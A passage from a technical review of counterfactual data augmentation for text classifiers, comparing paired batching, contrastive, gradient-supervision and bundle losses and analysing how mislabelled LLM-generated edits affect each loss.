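| Task and model | Shuffled, cross-entropy | Paired, cross-entropy | Shuffled, contrastive | Paired, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 86.34 | 86.63 | 87.16 | 87.66 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 87.65 | 87.84 | 89.07 | 89.87 |
| Sentiment, SBERT | 85.14 | 85.30 | 85.49 | 85.93 |
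| Sentiment, T5 | 88.12 | 88.71 | 88.77 | 89.58 |
| NLI, BERT | 52.69 | 53.52 | 54.15 | 55.59 |
| NLI, RoBERTa | 63.82 | 65.96 | 65.34 | 66.78 |
| NLI, SBERT | 51.57 | 51.90 | 52.39 | 53.27 |
| NLI, T5 | 63.74 | 63.20 | 64.10 | 64.98 |

These averages are recalculated from the accuracies on the individual test sets, because some of the averages printed in the ablation don't match them. For RoBERTa with PairCFR on sentiment, the paper prints 89.61 in the ablation and 89.87 in its main comparison, and the individual scores average 89.87. For T5 on NLI with cross-entropy, it prints 63.85 for shuffled batches and 62.83 for paired ones, but the individual scores average 63.74 and 63.20. Using the recalculated averages reduces the apparent harm from pairing in this case from 1.0 points to 0.5.

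### The share depends on the order of the steps

In the BERT figures above, pairing is added last. Adding it before the contrastive term is equally valid, and its gain is then the difference between the two cross-entropy columns. For BERT on sentiment, pairing's gain then falls from 0.51 to 0.29 points, and the contrastive term's rises from 0.81 to 1.03.

The table below shows both, with the share of PairCFR's total gain over plain augmentation in brackets. The differences are in points, computed before rounding.

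| Task and model | Total gain | Pairing added before the contrastive term | Pairing added after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 1.32 | 0.29 (22%) | 0.51 (38%) |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 2.22 | 0.19 (9%) | 0.80 (36%) |
| Sentiment, SBERT | 0.80 | 0.17 (21%) | 0.45 (56%) |
| Sentiment, T5 | 1.45 | 0.59 (40%) | 0.81 (55%) |
| NLI, BERT | 2.90 | 0.83 (29%) | 1.44 (50%) |
| NLI, RoBERTa | 2.96 | 2.14 (72%) | 1.44 (49%) |
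| NLI, SBERT | 1.70 | 0.32 (19%) | 0.88 (52%) |
| NLI, T5 | 1.24 | −0.54 | 0.88 (71%) |
| Mean | 1.82 | 0.50 (27%) | 0.90 (49%) |

On average, pairing accounts for 0.5 to 0.9 points of accuracy, a quarter to a half of PairCFR's gain over plain augmentation. The rest comes from a loss that needs only labels.

The gap between 0.5 and 0.9 is an interaction, because pairing helps more when the contrastive term is present. This makes sense because the contrastive term pushes hardest on the negatives closest to the anchor. The closest possible negative is the anchor's own edit, which a shuffled batch almost never contains. Cross-entropy scores each text separately, so paired batches can affect it only by changing which gradients the optimizer adds together in one step.

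Paired batches can also reduce accuracy. When T5 was trained on NLI with paired batches and cross-entropy alone, its accuracy fell by 1.3 and 0.9 points on the two halves of MNLI and by 1.0 on the Spelling Error set. This may be because paired batches contain fewer different originals than shuffled ones, so each update covers less variety. Adding the contrastive term more than made up for the drop.

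Pairing accounted for a much larger share of the gain in the triplet experiment of Choi and colleagues. Their loss gained nearly 2 points when the partners were masked copies of the anchor, but almost nothing when they were other texts with suitable labels. A triplet has a single negative, so the choice of that text matters a great deal, whereas the contrastive term already gets several useful negatives from a shuffled batch. The value of pairing therefore probably differs between losses, and the range of a quarter to a half applies to PairCFR.

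### Significance tests

Qiu and colleagues compared the four arrangements with paired t-tests across random seeds. They tested each change with four models on nine outside test sets, which gives 36 comparisons. The table counts the comparisons with a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce about two of these per change.

| Change | Better | Worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing, cross-entropy alone | 9 | 4 | 23 |
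| Pairing, with the contrastive term | 21 | 0 | 15 |
| Contrastive term, shuffled batches | 14 | 1 | 21 |
| Contrastive term, paired batches | 26 | 0 | 10 |

Paired batching is therefore unreliable on its own. Combined with the contrastive term, it helped in more than half of the comparisons and never clearly hurt.

Some of the p-values look wrong. For T5 on sentiment, the row that tests pairing and the row that tests the contrastive term share four of their five values exactly, and the fifth differs only in the third decimal place. The pattern holds when T5 is excluded. Pairing then improves 6 of 27 comparisons and worsens 1 with cross-entropy alone, and improves 16 of 27 with the contrastive term. For SBERT on Amazon reviews, pairing lowered accuracy from 83.94% to 83.55%, with a standard deviation of 0.39 in both conditions, and the paper gives a p-value of about one in a hundred million.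 With ten seeds, a p-value that small would require a correlation of about 0.99 between the paired and unpaired runs' accuracies, which is hard to believe because the runs saw their data in different orders.

Pairing also reduced the standard deviation across seeds, averaged over all models and outside test sets, from 1.47 to 1.10 points with cross-entropy alone and from 1.03 to 0.73 with the contrastive term. For a developer who can train only once, this reduction may matter about as much as the gain in average accuracy.

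### The Negation set and RoBERTa

RoBERTa on NLI is the only case in the table where pairing helped more before the contrastive term was added than after. With cross-entropy alone, paired batching raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the Negation set from 45.8% to 54.4%, and on each of the other four sets by about half a point. Negation therefore accounted for 80% of the 2.14-point average gain.

Much of that rise only recovered what RoBERTa had lost by training on shuffled edits. It scored 52.5% on Negation after training on originals only. Adding the shuffled edits lowered that by nearly 7 points, and paired batching raised it to 2 points above the originals-only score. It is unclear why paired batching helped, because it should strengthen the link between "not" and contradiction when a worker made a contradiction by adding "not" and the batch holds two texts that differ mainly in that word. The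 rise is too large to be variation between seeds, but no other model gained as much as a point on Negation from paired batching with cross-entropy.

Without Negation, RoBERTa looks like the other models. Its total gain is 1.35 points, of which pairing contributes 0.53 if added before the contrastive term and 0.86 if added after it. Averaged over all eight cases, again without Negation, pairing contributes 0.26 points if added before the contrastive term and 0.76 if added after it, out of a total gain of 1.58. The upper estimate of pairing's share of the gain stays at about half, while the lower estimate drops from a quarter to a sixth.

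### Other differences between the runs

Every paired batch of reviews is half positive and half negative, because each original comes with an edit of the opposite label. Only about one in five shuffled batches of 16 is split exactly eight to eight. Balanced batches give each anchor a steady number of positives and negatives, which could help a contrastive loss by itself. The ablation has no shuffled run with balanced batches in which no text appears with its partner, so the gains attributed to pairing above may include a gain from balance.

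The settings may also favour the paired runs. The paper lists one tuned weight and temperature for PairCFR per model and task, and doesn't mention a separate search for the shuffled contrastive runs. If those runs used the same values, their settings were chosen for batches that contain each anchor's edit. This would matter most for RoBERTa and T5 on sentiment, where the temperature was so low that the contrastive term depends almost entirely on the closest negative.

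For BERT on NLI, the treatment of neutral examples is a more serious problem. PairCFR scored 55.59% with neutral examples left out of the contrastive term and 53.92% with them included. The shuffled contrastive run scored 54.15%, but the paper doesn't specify whether that run left them out. If it did, pairing raised the score by 1.4 points, but if it included them, pairing lowered the score by 0.2 points.

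Some of the gain from pairing comes from a generally better-trained model rather than from greater robustness. With the contrastive term, pairing raised accuracy by an average of 0.5 points on ordinary IMDb reviews and SNLI pairs, and 0.9 points on the outside test sets. With cross-entropy alone, the gains were 0.2 and 0.5 points. The part that comes from better training might shrink with more data or a stronger starting model.

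All of these numbers come from one research group, four models of at most 250 million parameters, and the two sets of human edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected. The experiments don't cover edits made by language models, which often change more than a human editor would. Pairing would probably add less when an edit is far from its original, because the edit is then no longer the anchor's closest negative.

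### Gradient supervision compared with paired batching alone

The ablation, which uses paired batches with cross-entropy alone, is also a better baseline for testing gradient supervision than plain augmentation. Teney and colleagues did not include it in their 2020 experiments, so their gains may come partly from the paired batches. Their random-pair control doesn't settle this, because it kept the gradient loss and changed only which examples were paired.

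Qiu and colleagues also used paired batches when they re-ran gradient supervision, so the proper baseline is cross-entropy with paired batches. The table gives average out-of-distribution accuracy in percent.

| Model | Sentiment, paired batching | Sentiment, gradient loss | Change | NLI, paired batching | NLI, gradient loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.63 | 86.61 | −0.02 | 53.52 | 54.20 | +0.67 |
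| RoBERTa | 87.84 | 88.15 | +0.31 | 65.96 | 65.06 | −0.90 |
| SBERT | 85.30 | 84.34 | −0.96 | 51.90 | 51.72 | −0.18 |
| T5 | 88.71 | 86.18 | −2.53 | 63.20 | 63.18 | −0.02 |

The gradient loss did better in two of the eight comparisons, and the average change was −0.45 points. Most of that drop comes from T5 on sentiment, where some training runs probably failed. Without it, the average change is −0.16. Compared with plain augmentation, the same runs had seemed to do slightly better in five of eight cases.

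The effect of pairing is clearest for BERT on sentiment, where the gradient loss beat plain augmentation by 0.27 points and paired batching alone beat plain augmentation by 0.29. RoBERTa's gain from the gradient loss on NLI also disappears when compared with paired batching alone. That gain came almost entirely from the Negation set, where the gradient loss reached 51.4% and paired batching without the loss reached 54.4%.

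The exception is BERT on NLI, where the gradient loss beat paired batching by about 1.0 and 1.4 points on the two halves of MNLI and by 3.1 on the Word Overlap set, but trailed it by 2.3 on Negation. So the loss may well help this model beyond what the paired batches do. The method seems sensitive to the weight of the gradient loss, and the paper doesn't report how that weight was chosen, so a careful search might improve some of the other results.

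ECF, Fan and colleagues' method, which combines an invariance term with a pair term, does somewhat better by this standard. It beat paired batching by at least 0.8 points in three of the eight cases and by 0.2 in a fourth, tied in one, and did worse in three, one of which was the apparent training failure of SBERT on NLI.

### Bundles of related questions

Some question-answering datasets already contain pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, so they provide a different kind of evidence. In *Learning with Instance Bundles for Reading Comprehension*, Dua, Dasigi and colleagues (2021) trained T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, to answer questions about a passage. They grouped closely related questions and answers into "instance bundles". In one bundle, the passage describes two plant genera, Marsilea with about 65 species and Brabejum with one, and the questions ask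 which genus has more species and which has fewer.

Their most successful loss, which they call question conditional, takes the correct answer $a$ to a question $q$ and compares how likely the model finds that answer under each question in the bundle $B$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{QC} = -\log \frac{p(a \mid q)}{\sum_{q' \in B} p(a \mid q')}$$

Suppose the model ignores the difference between "more" and "less" and gives each plant a probability of 0.3 under both questions, with the rest on other answers. The cross-entropy is 1.20 per question and the new loss is 0.69. If the model learns only that the answer must be one of the two plants and raises both probabilities to 0.45, the cross-entropy falls to 0.80, but the new loss stays at 0.69. The new loss falls only when the model treats the two questions differently. Dua and colleagues add this loss to cross-entropy because, used alone, it gives no signal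 about the many answers outside the bundle and performs much worse.

Dua and colleagues tested this on ROPES, a dataset whose questions were written in close pairs. They found the pairs by searching the training set for questions that share at least 80% of their words but have different answers. The training texts are therefore the same with and without the loss, and only the grouping is new. The table gives the percentage of development set answers that exactly matched the correct answer.

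| Training on ROPES | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 65.7 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.3 |
| Comparing answers in the bundle | 74.5 |
| Comparing questions in the bundle | 76.6 |

Unlikelihood training directly lowers the probability of the other question's answer. Each extra loss was applied to a model already trained with cross-entropy, and continuing with cross-entropy alone never improved that model, so longer training does not explain the gain. The best loss added 10.9 points, far more than any pair loss added to plain augmentation in the sentiment and NLI experiments. These figures are from the April 2021 preprint. In the abstract of the version published that November, Dua and colleagues report a largest gain of 9 points instead of 11.

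Much of the gain doesn't require the paired question. Comparing the two answers under a single question gave 8.8 of the 10.9 points, and this requires only a plausible wrong answer to that question. On the full HotpotQA dataset, which has few natural pairs, the wrong answers came from the model's own guesses. This raised the F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, from 81.1 to 83.3 with no paired questions.

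For HotpotQA questions that compare two things, a program wrote the partner questions, for example by replacing "more" with "less" or negating the verb. Plain augmentation is a possible baseline here. Exact match was 70.9% with the original questions, 73.4% with the generated questions added as ordinary examples, and 77.4% with the question-conditional loss, so the generated questions added 2.5 points and the loss another 4.0. On a stricter measure, the share of bundles in which the model answered every question correctly, the generated questions added more than the loss. That share rose from 51.2% to 76.7% with the generated questions (25.5 points) and to 87.3% with the loss (another 10.6 points).

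The pairing can also help after training. If a program generates the opposite question at test time, the model can answer both together under the rule that each answer belongs to only one question. This raised the F1 score of a model trained only with cross-entropy from 79 to 85.5, almost the same as the 85.8 that a model trained with the bundle loss reached on single questions. Combining the bundle loss with joint answering gave 90.1. So for comparison questions, a developer could get about the same benefit without retraining, but the model would have to answer a second question for every query.

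The loss raised the score on Quoref, another reading dataset, only from 84.8 to 85.0. Dua and colleagues had no close question pairs there, so they used answers sampled from the model, most of which were ungrammatical variants of its top answer. They conclude that the method depends on close bundles, but they didn't train with random bundles for comparison. Different questions about the same passage would be a better control than random questions from other passages, because the model would give "Marsilea" almost no probability under the random questions and the loss would be near zero. All the tests used development data from the same datasets as the training, so they measure accuracy on close pairs rather than robustness on unfamiliar text.

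In *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (2021), Gupta, Singh and colleagues train a model that answers a question through intermediate steps, which have no labels in the training data. When two questions share a step, such as finding the same set of field goals in a report of a football game, an extra consistency loss trains the model to give the same result for that step in both. The questions they add need no answers. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting and arithmetic, they report that the loss improved results both on data like the training set and on data unlike it. A control with random partners would make little sense here, because two unrelated questions have no step in common whose results should agree.

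For questions that take several steps to answer, the pair adds information that the label lacks, since the correct answer doesn't show which steps led to it. A sentiment label leaves out less, so a pair would probably add less there. The PairCFR ablation separates the effect of the loss from that of the new texts, but the SALAD paper and the 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues do not.

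## What happens to each loss when generated pairs are wrong

People wrote and checked the edits in the PairCFR ablation. Language models produce edits much more cheaply, but some have the wrong label, and the label determines whether a pair loss pushes two texts apart.

### How often generated edits miss their label

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to label edits from five language models of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They used two prompting methods and collected labels for 45 edits per combination of model, method and dataset. On SST-2, 42% to 73% of the edits had actually changed the sentiment, with a mean of 58%. On AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted into four topics, 62% to 87% had changed the topic. On SNLI, people found a changed label every time, which the researchers attribute to annotators following the inserted keywords. With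 45 edits per combination, each rate has a standard error of up to about 7 points. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may fail less often.

Some edited texts mix features of the original and target labels. A model asked to turn a baseball report into business news wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson had "struck out 14 deals" and helped end a losing streak in the stock market, but the article still describes a game between the Arizona Diamondbacks and the New York Mets.

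Models used to check the labels make systematic errors. Qwen2.5-7B classified 86% of its own SST-2 edits as changing the sentiment, while people classified 62% of them that way. On SNLI, the judges instead missed many label flips that people accepted. Even the best judge differed from people by 22.78 points on average. Judges fine-tuned on the dataset were the best at classifying unedited texts but among the worst at matching people's judgments of edits, possibly because they had learned the dataset's shortcuts, which edits leave in place.

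Human edits contain errors too. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to edit SNLI premises, filtered the results, and had three annotators label each text in a random sample. The annotators gave the intended label to 83.1% of the filtered GPT-3 edits and 82.6% of the human edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected. The label changed, whether or not to the intended one, in 93.3% of the GPT-3 edits and 88.2% of the human edits.

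If an edit should turn an entailment into a contradiction but produces a neutral pair, cross-entropy receives a wrong label. A loss term that pushes the edit away from its original is still right, because the two labels differ. By the annotators' figures, about 17% of the GPT-3 edits would give cross-entropy a wrong label, but only 7% would be wrongly pushed away from their originals.

### Three faults and their effects

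An edit can fail to change a label it should have changed, change a label it should have preserved, or change much more of the text than necessary. The table shows how each fault affects training.

| Loss | The flip failed | A label meant to stay changed | The edit changed too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | predictions become less confident | predictions become less confident | little harm if the label is right |
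| Gradient supervision | output follows words that don't matter | not used on such pairs | every changed word counts as a reason |
| Contrastive | separates texts that share a label | draws together texts with different labels | the edit acts like any other negative |
| Triplet | separates texts that share a label | draws together texts with different labels | the margin is met too easily |
| Consistency | not used on such pairs | weakens a real reason for the label | model ignores everything that changed |

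A consistency loss works worst when an edit changes a label that should have stayed the same. In the earlier example, where editors reversed the genre of some reviews, a penalty weight of 10 left a weight of 0.59 on the verdict and 0.01 on the genre. If a tenth of the edited reviews also reverse the verdict by accident, the penalty acts on the verdict too, and the best weights become 0.11 on the verdict and 0.01 on the genre. The model still follows the verdict, but its outputs are only about a fifth as large, and in a model with more features, other features could outweigh the verdict.

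An edit that changes too much usually does little harm under cross-entropy, which treats it as one more labelled example. It does more harm under gradient supervision, which then penalizes a classifier that correctly uses only the verdict. If the edit changes the verdict and four irrelevant features by equal amounts, that classifier's gradient has a cosine of 0.45 with the step from the original to the edit, giving a loss of 0.55. The contrastive and triplet losses gain little from such a pair.

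### When one flip in five fails

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, each with one edit meant to reverse its sentiment. A fifth of the edits fail but are given the opposite label anyway. Of every 20 texts that are really unfavourable, ten are originals, eight are successful edits of favourable reviews, and two are failed edits of unfavourable reviews, wrongly labelled "positive".

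A model that uses only the sentiment minimizes cross-entropy by giving these texts a probability of 0.1 for "positive" instead of 0, so it is less confident but still predicts the right label. Even if every edit failed, the probability would rise only to 0.5, because the correctly labelled originals balance the edits. If the model can recognize edits by their style, it assigns a probability of 0.2 to the edits and 0 to the originals.

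The errors also teach the model a weak version of the shortcut in reverse. If 90% of the unfavourable originals concern horror films and 90% of the favourable ones concern romances, most of the wrong "positive" labels fall on horror reviews. The best probability of "positive" is then 0.16 for an unfavourable horror review and 0.02 for an unfavourable romance review, so the model learns to associate horror slightly with "positive". This calculation assumes that failures occur at random. If they are concentrated in ironic reviews, for example, the model can learn the wrong label for irony. A large network can also memorize individual mistakes.

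A contrastive loss treats the failed edit as a negative for its original, although both texts have the same sentiment. The encoder can separate them only through the changed words, which don't affect the label. If the language model only added that the cinema was comfortable, the encoder has to give weight to that detail.

The temperature determines how strong this push is. As the encoder learns to represent sentiment, successful edits move away from their originals, but failed edits stay close because their sentiment hasn't changed. In the table's example, an anchor in a batch of 16 reviews has a similarity of 0.9 to a positive and 0.1 to seven ordinary negatives. Its similarity to its own edit is 0.1 if the flip succeeded and 0.95 if it failed. As before, the push is the edit's share of the denominator divided by the temperature, and the last column accounts for how slowly the cosine of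 two nearly parallel vectors changes.

| Temperature | Push from a successful edit | Push from a failed edit | Ratio | Ratio of the forces on the anchor's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.48 | 9.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.07 | 0.00016 | 9.59 | 62,000 | 19,000 |

If one edit in five fails, a contrastive loss with a temperature of 0.7, typical of the PairCFR runs on natural language inference, pushes the failed edit away from its original about as hard as it pushes each successful one, so the four successful pairs outweigh it. At 0.07, which Qiu and colleagues used for RoBERTa and T5 on sentiment, nearly all of the push between originals and their edits comes from the failed pairs, because the loss treats mislabelled negatives as hard ones.

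A triplet loss does not weight negatives by closeness. But if the margin applies to each triplet separately, successful triplets stop contributing to the gradient once they meet the margin, while failed ones still contribute at full strength. Suppose the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by 1.5 in four successful triplets and by only 0.1 in a failed one. With a margin of 1, the successful triplets each have a loss of 0 and the failed one has a loss of 0.9. If the margin applies to the batch average instead, as in the printed loss of *SALAD*, the average difference is 1.22 and the loss is 0. Averaging may partly explain how SALAD improved accuracy with edits whose labels nobody had checked, but the share of failed edits in its training data is unknown. The paper's measures of edit quality can't be used to estimate that share, because they reward new words and similarity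 to the original, and an edit can have both without changing the label.

Gradient supervision gives every pair equal weight, so a failed edit that changes one trivial word counts as much as a successful one. If the failed edits change unrelated things, their steps largely cancel. If the language model keeps making the same irrelevant change, they don't cancel. With four successful steps of $(1, 0)$ for every failed step of $(0, 1)$, the sum points along $(4, 1)$, which is 14 degrees off the right direction. The random pairs in Teney and colleagues' experiments are the extreme case, in which few steps are informative. ECF's pair term should tolerate failed flips better because it penalizes only differences that don't affect the label's logit, and a failed edit usually has few of those.

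### Using the pair to correct the label

The original can also help to establish the edit's true label before training. Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, generated edits with Polyjuice, a program that changes a sentence according to an instruction such as "negation" or "insert". The instruction doesn't specify a label, so an edit may or may not flip the original's label. For example, changing "This movie is great" to "This movie is supposed to be great" can turn praise into a complaint.

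The labeller is a RoBERTa model that takes the original text, its known label and the edited text, and predicts the edited text's label. Because the two texts share most of their words, the labeller mainly has to judge whether the change reverses the known label. A second version also receives the predictions for both texts from the classifier being trained. If that classifier regularly misclassifies texts containing "supposed to be", the labeller can learn to correct the error.

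The researchers tested the method on sentiment in SST-2 and on pairs of Quora questions, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. They had 4,000 original sentences and 2,000 human-labelled edits for SST-2, and 20,000 originals and 1,911 human-labelled edits for Quora. For each dataset, they used 1,000 edits for training and the rest for testing. The labeller learned from 100 human labels, then labelled the other 900 edits. The classifier, also a RoBERTa model, trained on all 1,000 edits with cross-entropy and no pair loss, so the pairing affected it only through the labels.

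They compared the labeller with several cheaper ways of labelling the 900 edits:

- keeping the original's label, except for negations, which get the opposite label
- trusting the existing classifier's prediction for the edit
- multiplying the classifier's probabilities for the original and the edit, label by label, and choosing the label with the larger product
- training a labeller on random pairs of original sentences

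The multiplication rule favours the original's label. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the original and 0.2 for the edit. The products are 0.19 for "positive" and 0.04 for "negative", so the edit keeps the label "positive" although the classifier gives it a 0.8 probability of being negative. With two labels, the rule flips the label only if the classifier gives the new label a higher probability for the edit than it gives the old label for the original.

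The table gives error rates on SST-2, in percent. The first column is the mean over eight types of held-out Polyjuice edit, and the second is the mean over six outside datasets of reviews and tweets.

| Labels for the generated edits | Held-out edits | Outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No edits in training | 19.2 | 13.6 |
| Original's label | 7.3 | 14.3 |
| Existing classifier | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Multiplied probabilities | 7.8 | 13.7 |
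| Labeller trained on random pairs | 5.2 | 15.3 |
| Only the 100 human-labelled edits | 5.0 | not reported |
| Pairwise labeller | not reported | 12.5 |
| Pairwise labeller with classifier predictions | not reported | 11.2 |
| Same, with newly generated edits | 1.9 | 9.6 |

Training on the 100 human-labelled edits alone gave a lower error on held-out edits than adding 900 more with guessed labels. On the outside datasets, training with the guessed labels did no better than training without edits. Wrong labels therefore did more damage than the calculation that assumed random failures would predict, probably because a classifier that labels its own training data repeats its mistakes.

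On the outside datasets, the pairwise labeller lowered the error by 1.1 points, adding the classifier's predictions lowered it by another 1.2, and generating new edits where the labeller was uncertain lowered it by another 1.6. The last step changes the texts as well as the labels, so not all of the gain comes from better labels. It is also unclear how much of the gain 100 human labels would have given on their own, because the comparison on these datasets leaves out that baseline.

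The percentages in Balashankar and colleagues' abstract are easy to misread. They report an 18–20% improvement in "robustness", meaning accuracy on held-out edits from the same program that wrote the training edits. This figure seems to be in percentage points, since the average error in the table falls by 17 points, or 90% in relative terms. They also report 14–21% fewer errors on the outside datasets, but in their results those errors fall by 2.0 to 7.1 points, or 22% to 36% in relative terms, neither of which matches the abstract.

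The labeller handled new types of edit well. When the researchers left one type out of the labeller's training data, the classifier's average error on that type was 2.0%, almost the same as before. When they left it out of the classifier's training data too, the error rose to 9.4%, so the classifier still needed to see varied edits. Some of the human labels are also doubtful. For example, "A dog is embraced by the dog" is labelled positive and the same sentence with "not" is labelled negative, although neither expresses an opinion.

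### Filtering and weighting

DISCO discards doubtful edits instead of relabelling them. It works in three steps:

1. A parser splits the premise into phrases. GPT-3 replaces one phrase at a time, with an instruction to make the intended label correct.
2. A program discards edits that copy parts of the prompt, share too many words with the hypothesis, or rely on negation words to flip the label.
3. A teacher, a DeBERTa model trained for natural language inference, checks how much the probability of the intended label has risen.

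For a hypothesis $H$, an original premise $P$, its edit $P'$ and an intended label $l'$, the rise is

$$\Delta_{l'} = p(l' \mid P', H) - p(l' \mid P, H).$$

If the teacher gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.05 before the edit and 0.85 after it, the rise is 0.80. This filter uses the pair because it compares the edited text with its own original. The second step also targets word overlap and negation, the two shortcuts that Joshi and He found the human edits had strengthened.

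Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 100,000 SNLI examples, with and without the filtered edits. The edits raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.5% and from 79.1% to 80.2% on the harder versions of the two MNLI halves, and from 73.4% to 77.7% on QNLI. Training on all 549,367 SNLI examples gave 78.5%, 78.2% and 64.5% on the same three tests, so more data alone doesn't explain the gain. All of these runs used plain augmentation. None used unfiltered GPT-3 edits, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

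A rough comparison in the SALAD paper is less favourable to filtering. RoBERTa-large averaged 68.0% on the harder MNLI sets after training on DISCO's filtered edits, about the same as the 68.8% it averaged with SALAD's unfiltered edits and no pair loss. The two sets of edits differ in much more than the filter, but filtering didn't prevent the usual drop from the 73.6% reached without edits.

Filtering reduces the number of failed pairs but not the force each remaining one exerts. If a fifth of the edits fail, and a filter keeps 90% of the successful edits and 20% of the failed ones, failed edits make up about 5% of the remaining pairs. In the example with a temperature of 0.07, that 5% would still produce nearly all of the force pushing originals and edits apart. Filtering should therefore work better with a higher temperature.

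The choice of judge also matters, but the evidence on how much is weak. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on 500 originals and their edits, with labels from different judges, and report that judges closer to human opinion gave better and more robust models. The rank correlation behind this claim was 0.41 on AG News and weak on the other two datasets. Training without edits gave 76.6% accuracy on ordinary AG News articles. Adding edits from Qwen2.5-7B raised this to 83.1% with Qwen2.5-7B's own labels and to 88.1% with labels from a fine-tuned BERT judge, even though that judge matched people poorly. The BERT judge had learned from a much larger AG News training set, so its labels may have passed on that knowledge even when they were wrong about the edits.

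A developer could limit the effect of a doubtful pair by multiplying its loss term by the estimated probability that its flip succeeded, so that a pair with a probability of 0.5 gets half the weight of a certain one. The pairwise labeller could supply this probability, but Balashankar and colleagues didn't use its certainty to control label errors, which they name as a limitation. The labeller could also separate failed flips from successful ones. Once its label is corrected, a failed flip forms a label-preserving pair with the original, which a consistency loss can use and a contrastive loss can treat as a positive example instead of a negative one.

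### An experiment that varies the share of wrong pairs

There seems to be no published experiment that varies the share of faulty pairs under a pair loss. Qiu and colleagues' results provide some indirect evidence, although they used only human edits. They trained on human SNLI edits that the DISCO annotators also checked, and those annotators found that about 12% had kept the original label. If the annotators were right, PairCFR improved accuracy even though a moderate share of the flips had failed. It did so at high temperatures, where the calculation above predicts the least harm. Some of the 12% may reflect real disagreement about borderline sentence pairs.

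Researchers could test this directly by starting with human-edited pairs whose labels several people have confirmed, then replacing 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the edits with a language model's failed edits of the same originals, while keeping the intended labels. The replacements should be real failed edits, not texts with randomly flipped labels, because the harm should come from their closeness to the original. Each rate would need the four runs of the PairCFR ablation at several temperatures, with every run tuned separately. A second version could use edits that have the right label but change too much, to separate the effect of wrong labels from that of excessive editing.

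The main result would be the rate of wrong pairs at which pairing stops helping. In the PairCFR ablation, pairing added less than a point of accuracy on average, so a little harm from wrong pairs could cancel the gain. Given how much accuracy varied between seeds in that ablation, the experiment would need about 50 seeds per run for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference on one test set.
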